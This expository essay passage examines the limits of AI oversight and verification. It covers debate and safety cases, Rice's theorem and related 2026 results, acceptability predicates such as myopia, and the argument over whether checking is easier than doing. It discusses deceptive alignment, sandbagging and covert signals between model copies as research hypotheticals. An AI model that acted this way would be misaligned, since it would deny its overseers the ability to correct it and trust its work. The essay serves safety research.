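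The safety case also needs to state when it stops applying. DeepMind limited it to the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not say what observed behaviour would end it sooner. The reviewers point out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind says the model lacks, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it only as research.

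### What each method leaves to judgement

| | Debate | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What someone can check | One disputed step | Each piece of evidence, such as a proof or a test score |
| Who looks for errors | An opponent rewarded for finding them | The developer and any outside reviewers |
| What needs judgement | The final question, and whether the claim was divided properly | Whether the evidence supports the sub-claims, and whether they support the top claim |
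| What can go wrong unnoticed | Neither side can find the error, or the judge is persuaded by something irrelevant | Every listed statement is true, but something is missing |

Counting primes suits debate well because, if a total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts that add up to it must also be wrong. A safety case has no such guarantee. All its evidence can be accurate and all its sub-claims true while its top claim is false, because the case omits a way for harm to occur. A debate about whether an AI system is safe would have the same weakness. Alice would have to divide "this system is safe" into parts, and a judge who ruled only on the last part would never consider whether the division had left something out. Bob could object to the division, but then the judge would have to settle a broad question again.

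An outside review gives a safety case some of the benefits of debate. The DeepMind reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they wrote three opposing arguments. Unlike Bob, they could object to anything, including what the case did not mention. That freedom made the review slow. It took four person-months, which is a long time for a company that releases several models a year.

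Someone still has to read the safety case and decide whether to accept it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that a well-written case no longer shows that anyone understands the system, partly because AI can now generate such documents. They propose requiring the person responsible to explain the case, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it when something changes. They designed tests of these abilities in a trial built around a fictional robotics company, but have not yet given the tests to a decision-maker.

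## Whether the tradeoff is unavoidable

Debates and safety cases leave some questions to unchecked judgement, as did every other method in the cases above. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that better tools cannot change this. He claims that no system can be both fully general and certifiably safe, because the mathematical limits on all computer programs make the two properties incompatible. The mathematics he starts from is well established, but it rules out less than he claims.

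### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to predict correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect predictor D existed. Somebody could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, loops forever if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will loop forever. D would be wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

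In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost every question about what programs do. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The explainer *Rice's Theorem* points out that no fully general procedure can therefore check whether code is free of bugs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so a simple search can still check whether the code contains the word "send".

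To see why the theorem holds, suppose the charity had a checker C that could decide whether any given program ever emails an outsider.

1. Take any program M and input w, and ask whether M stops when it runs on w.
2. Write a new program P that first runs M on w, suppressing anything M tries to send, and then emails an outsider.
3. If M stops, P goes on to email an outsider. If M never stops, P never sends anything.
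4. Running C on P would therefore reveal whether M stops. No program can do this for every M, so C cannot exist.

The same argument works for any other property of behaviour. A program that runs forever without doing anything visible either has the property or lacks it. Suppose q is a program that differs from this silent program on that property, and P runs M and then behaves like q. P behaves like q if M stops and like the silent program if it doesn't, so a checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

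### Two results from 2026

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, separates confirming that a program breaks a rule from confirming that it obeys one, a distinction Rice's theorem does not make. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs can express any computation and have no limit on time or memory. The table gives his results for three rules.

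| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first T steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about T steps to check |

Running a program until it performs the forbidden action proves a violation. But for some programs that never perform the action, no finite record can prove that they never will. A leak is harder to confirm than a forbidden action, because if a program has published more output for one value of the secret than for the other, the missing output may still appear later.

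A time limit makes every question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program, much like Turing's G, that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

This weakens the common objection that the theorems do not apply to real computers because real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita attributes a version of it to Melo and colleagues, who argue that AI designs guaranteed to halt can be verified. They are right in principle, but a program with only 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10³⁰ states before repeating one. A checker that had to step through all of them at a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years.

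Pérez-Acle also shows how to write a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever, never performs the forbidden action and is never certified. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and set aside those whose behaviour he could not establish. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of these. But every checker that used less than the full time limit failed against programs written to defeat it. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of AI systems, so the 1.6% figure doesn't apply to them. The contrast between random and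 purpose-written programs is still useful, because training against a check can favour whatever gets past it, as happened with test suites.

The other result uses *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow as one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output satisfies the policy". He considers any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list. For all sufficiently large n, he shows, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

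P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose it could, with n equal to a million. A program could then go through the system's proofs one by one until it found such a statement, and print the x in it. If the instructions for this search took 10,000 bits, x would have a complexity of little more than 10,000. But the system has proved that the complexity of x exceeds a million, which is a contradiction.

Hasan's proof doesn't support the conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. It shows only that the system can't prove both that x is compliant and that x is complex, and a safety verifier doesn't need to prove that x is complex. If the policy is that every email must begin with "Dear", a program can check the first word however complex the rest of the email is. The obstacle is the claim that x has complexity above n, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 can't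 be proved for large n, with or without a policy.

Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. The design is sensible, but his conclusion, if true, would undermine it, because an output the verifier could never certify would have no proof to carry.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that always answers and is right about every program. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as a proof that a copying loop never writes outside its block of memory. It also allows a checker that approves only safe programs but rejects some safe ones.

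Pérez-Acle illustrates the difference with a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unproven when he wrote. Testing cannot prove the program safe, though people have checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸. A proof would certify the program immediately. A gatekeeper without one can refuse to run the program, and the loss would be small.

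Some computer systems already work this way. Linux lets small programs run inside the core of the operating system only if one of its components can prove them safe. That component rejects some harmless programs, and programmers have to rewrite them in a form it can prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, the programmer supplies the proof, and the computer that receives the program only has to check that proof.

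In a comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro argues that nobody needs to verify software in general, which people cite the halting problem to call impossible, because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, makes a similar reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used the halting problem in a 2021 paper to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system. Fox (2024) also objects to the 2021 paper on technical grounds, finding that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being contained or moral.

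Omohundro's reply works well for software that people or AI systems write to be checked but, as he accepts, less well for current language models. Rice's theorem is not the main obstacle for these models either. A model does a fixed amount of computation to produce one token and then stops, so a tester could in principle try every prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Even a tester who tried them all would still need an exact definition of a deceptive answer, which Rice's theorem assumes is already given.

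Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell, for every certified self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next change to its own code. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate. But a developer could require every new version to come with its own proof, and keep the old version running until the new one has it. This would slow the system down and block some safe improvements. Gumbau Mezquita counts such proof-carrying code among the measures that give up some generality, speed or precision, so much of the disagreement is about how much has to be given up.

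Refusing to answer also limits what AI systems can do on reasoning tasks. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Under their strict definitions, an accurate and trusted system cannot always match human reasoning.

### Checking a sufficient condition

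An overseer who can afford to reject some safe systems needs only a sufficient condition. Pérez-Acle states this requirement for programs. Let P be the set of programs that obey the rule and O the set of programs that the gatekeeper must let through. The gatekeeper needs a checkable set A such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A contains everything the gatekeeper has to admit and nothing forbidden. It doesn't matter how A treats the programs in P that nobody needs.

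How many safe systems are rejected depends heavily on which checkable property is used. Pérez-Acle tried a crude condition on very small models of programs, admitting a model only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. This never let an unsafe model through, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe models with three states and 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, the equivalent condition was that a model must publish nothing, and the share of safe models admitted fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These losses occurred because the conditions were crude, since other methods can classify models this small perfectly.

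AI safety researchers have proposed the same strategy for trained models. Their main worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with some other aim behaves well during training to avoid correction. They suggest checking for a different property, called an *acceptability predicate*, that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia, which means that the model aims only at its immediate task and so has no reason to deceive people for the sake of a later goal.

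Let S(M) mean that model M is not catastrophic, A(M) that it has the acceptable property, and O(M) that the overseer believes it has the property. The proposal starts from two conditions:

for every M, if A(M) then S(M)

for every M, if S(M) and O(M) then A(M)

The first makes A a sufficient condition for safety. The second requires the overseer to be right when approving a safe model, but assumes nothing about dangerous models, because a deceptive one might fool any overseer. Together they leave five possibilities:

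| Safe | Acceptable | Overseer approves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A model people can use |
| Yes | Yes | No | A good model rejected by mistake |
| Yes | No | No | A safe model rejected because the property is stricter than safety |
| No | No | No | A dangerous model caught |
| No | No | Yes | A dangerous model approved |

The two conditions therefore do not prevent the worst outcome, shown in the last row, so the proposal adds three requirements on training. Training must start with a safe model. It must not be able to go from a usable model to a dangerous one in a single step, so it would first have to pass through safe models that the overseer rejects. Whenever it reaches one of these rejected models, the next step must lead away from danger. If all three requirements hold, training never produces a dangerous model, so the overseer never has to recognise one.

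The proposal checks for a precursor to deception because such a check can work while the model still has nothing to hide. By the time an overseer notices deception itself, the model may be trying to hide it, and training against it could make the model better at hiding.

The overseer has to give up every safe model outside the usable group. A wide band of rejected models gives the overseer more warning, but it may also exclude the most capable safe models, since a myopic model, for example, might be poor at long projects. The proposal therefore also requires that the best usable model not be much worse than the best safe one, and that the checks not make training much harder. It describes what a good property would have to do but doesn't prove that myopia or any other property meets all the requirements. For a language model, "cares only about its immediate task" may be almost as hard to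 verify as "is not deceptive".

### Whether checking is easier than doing

Finding a good sufficient condition might be too hard for people alone, so some researchers hope to delegate this and other safety research to AI. People would then have to check the research instead of doing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that they could. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". A buyer can test a computer chip without being able to design one, and far more people can follow a mathematical proof than could have found it. Christiano also expects AI systems to help by finding problems in ideas and suggesting improvements before the systems become catastrophically dangerous. He adds that his own plans do not centrally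 depend on verification being easier than generation.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that thorough research into a random object in his house would usually reveal a flaw he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. For instance, a badly placed chair, desk and screen give him a sore neck hours later, and he has to work out why. Companies have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the same problem in AI safety research, because people do not fully understand what they want or know what to look for.

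A commenter replied that the examples show only that checking is not always easy, whereas Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than doing. An unnoticed fault in a refrigerator counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would have been easier than finding the fault. This is a fair defence of what Christiano wrote, but an overseer has to be able to do the checking, which can be easier than doing the task and still be too hard.

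Another commenter accused Wentworth of defending the modest claim that some properties are hard to verify while relying on the much stronger claim that most important ones are. Wentworth answered that he does not need the stronger claim, because a single property that people cannot verify is enough to block delegation if survival depends on the system having it. His candidates for such a property include whether the system engages in strategic deception and whether it builds another AI.

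That answer is logically sound, but it does not show that such a property exists for every system people might want to use. A developer may be able to avoid the problem by checking a stricter property, or by limiting the system so that survival no longer depends on the property that is hard to verify. Wentworth has a stronger case that the difficulty ends up in the parts of a task people cannot check, because they can easily delegate the parts they can.

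Supporters of Christiano's view sometimes appeal to complexity theory, because most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. A commenter on Wentworth's post points out that this shows only that checking is easier than finding a solution for problems that people selected because they are easy to check. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves somebody's long-term values is not such a problem. Another commenter objects that this choice isn't a mathematical problem, so complexity theory can't support either side.

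How easy a claim is to check depends more on the type of claim than on the field. A claim that a program has a security flaw is much easier to check than a claim that it has none. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that could decide this for every program, but an overseer can avoid the hard cases by rejecting any program that is not obviously safe. A clever adversary might still write a program that looks obviously safe but isn't. Mistakes can also go unnoticed without an adversary. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

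### Whether checkable tasks prevent sandbagging

Even when people can check the result, an AI system might deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. One hypothesis is that this won't be a serious problem for checkable tasks because, with rare exceptions, people can use existing training methods to get a model to do any such task it is capable of, as long as the model is not wildly superhuman.

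Suppose people want to know whether a model can break into a computer that they cannot break into themselves. They can arrange for a picture of a blue banana to appear on the screen only if somebody breaks in, and then reward the model for making the banana appear. If the hypothesis is true, developers could measure many dangerous abilities more reliably and get useful work, such as finding security flaws, from models they don't trust.

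The hypothesis has drawn several objections:

- Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that occurs. If the model never makes a successful attempt, there is nothing to reward.
- A model might have a secret phrase that tells other copies of it to misbehave. People could check a guess by testing its effect, but the model could easily avoid ever producing the phrase during training.
- Researchers often say that a model is "capable" of a task if a little extra training would bring the ability out. On that definition, the hypothesis is true by definition.

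A reasonable answer to the last objection is to count a model as capable if about 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough to teach it the task, even if nobody has those demonstrations. Developers would then have to bring out the ability without them, though with a much larger budget, such as 1% of the cost of the model's initial training. This makes the hypothesis testable, at least on tasks where researchers have the demonstrations and can withhold them.

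The first objection is harder to answer. A model may not know which tasks people can do, so it takes a risk if it sandbags by failing a task on purpose. People who know how to do the task could train the model on demonstrations and change its aims in the process. This gives the model a reason not to sandbag, but it does not guarantee that training will work if the model sandbags anyway. The person who proposed the hypothesis was unsure whether it is true.

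### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat verification as an economic problem. In their model, a company can safely automate a task if doing it by machine costs less than a worker's wage and checking the result costs less than the company's budget for checks. They write the cost of checking as

c = w × t / E

where w is the wage of the person who checks, t is the delay before the result shows whether the work was good, and E is that person's experience. With the same expert, a result that takes two years to appear costs 730 times as much to check as one that appears the next day. The formula is a simplification and not an estimate from data, but it captures something that the comparison of checking with doing leaves out. A bad decision about a company's strategy may look good every quarter for years.

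Catalini and colleagues call verification *easy* when people can check an answer with much less effort than it takes to understand how the machine found it, as with mathematical proofs and the folded shapes of proteins. They call it *shaky* when the ability to produce something exceeds the ability to check it. Their examples are the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis, and thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

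Some properties of a product can be easy to check while others are hard. Chemists could confirm thalidomide's structure, and doctors could see that it helped patients sleep, but the harm to unborn children became apparent only months later. Easy checks are enough only if they cover the properties that matter. The model's condition for safe automation assumes that they do, so it is too lenient a test of safety.

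Companies also choose how much to spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues expect them to spend little where harm is spread thinly or the law rarely makes them pay for it, and more where they are liable. Using AI to check AI lowers the cost, but if both systems tend to miss the same errors, serious ones can get through even though every task is recorded as having passed inspection.

### Theorem, tendency and cost

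| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| No checker can always answer and be right about the behaviour of every program | Theorem |
| A checker that approves only safe programs must fail to approve some safe ones | Theorem, for programs without limits on time and memory |
| Checking a solution is easier than producing one | Tendency, weaker when an adversary is involved or people don't know what to look for |
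| People can get models to do their best on checkable tasks | Hypothesis, with plausible exceptions |
| Exhaustive checking of a finite system is impractical | Cost, often far beyond any possible budget |
| Expert review cannot keep up with AI output | Cost, which depends on wages, delays and liability |

Anyone who wants a single checker for all programs must accept some tradeoff, but the theorems do not determine how much an overseer has to give up in a particular case. For a copying loop, the overseer gives up almost nothing. For an AI system that must be both widely useful and free of hidden aims, nobody knows how much, because that depends on whether there is a sufficient condition that people can check and a capable system can meet. The theorems do not rule out such a condition, but no proposal has yet produced one.
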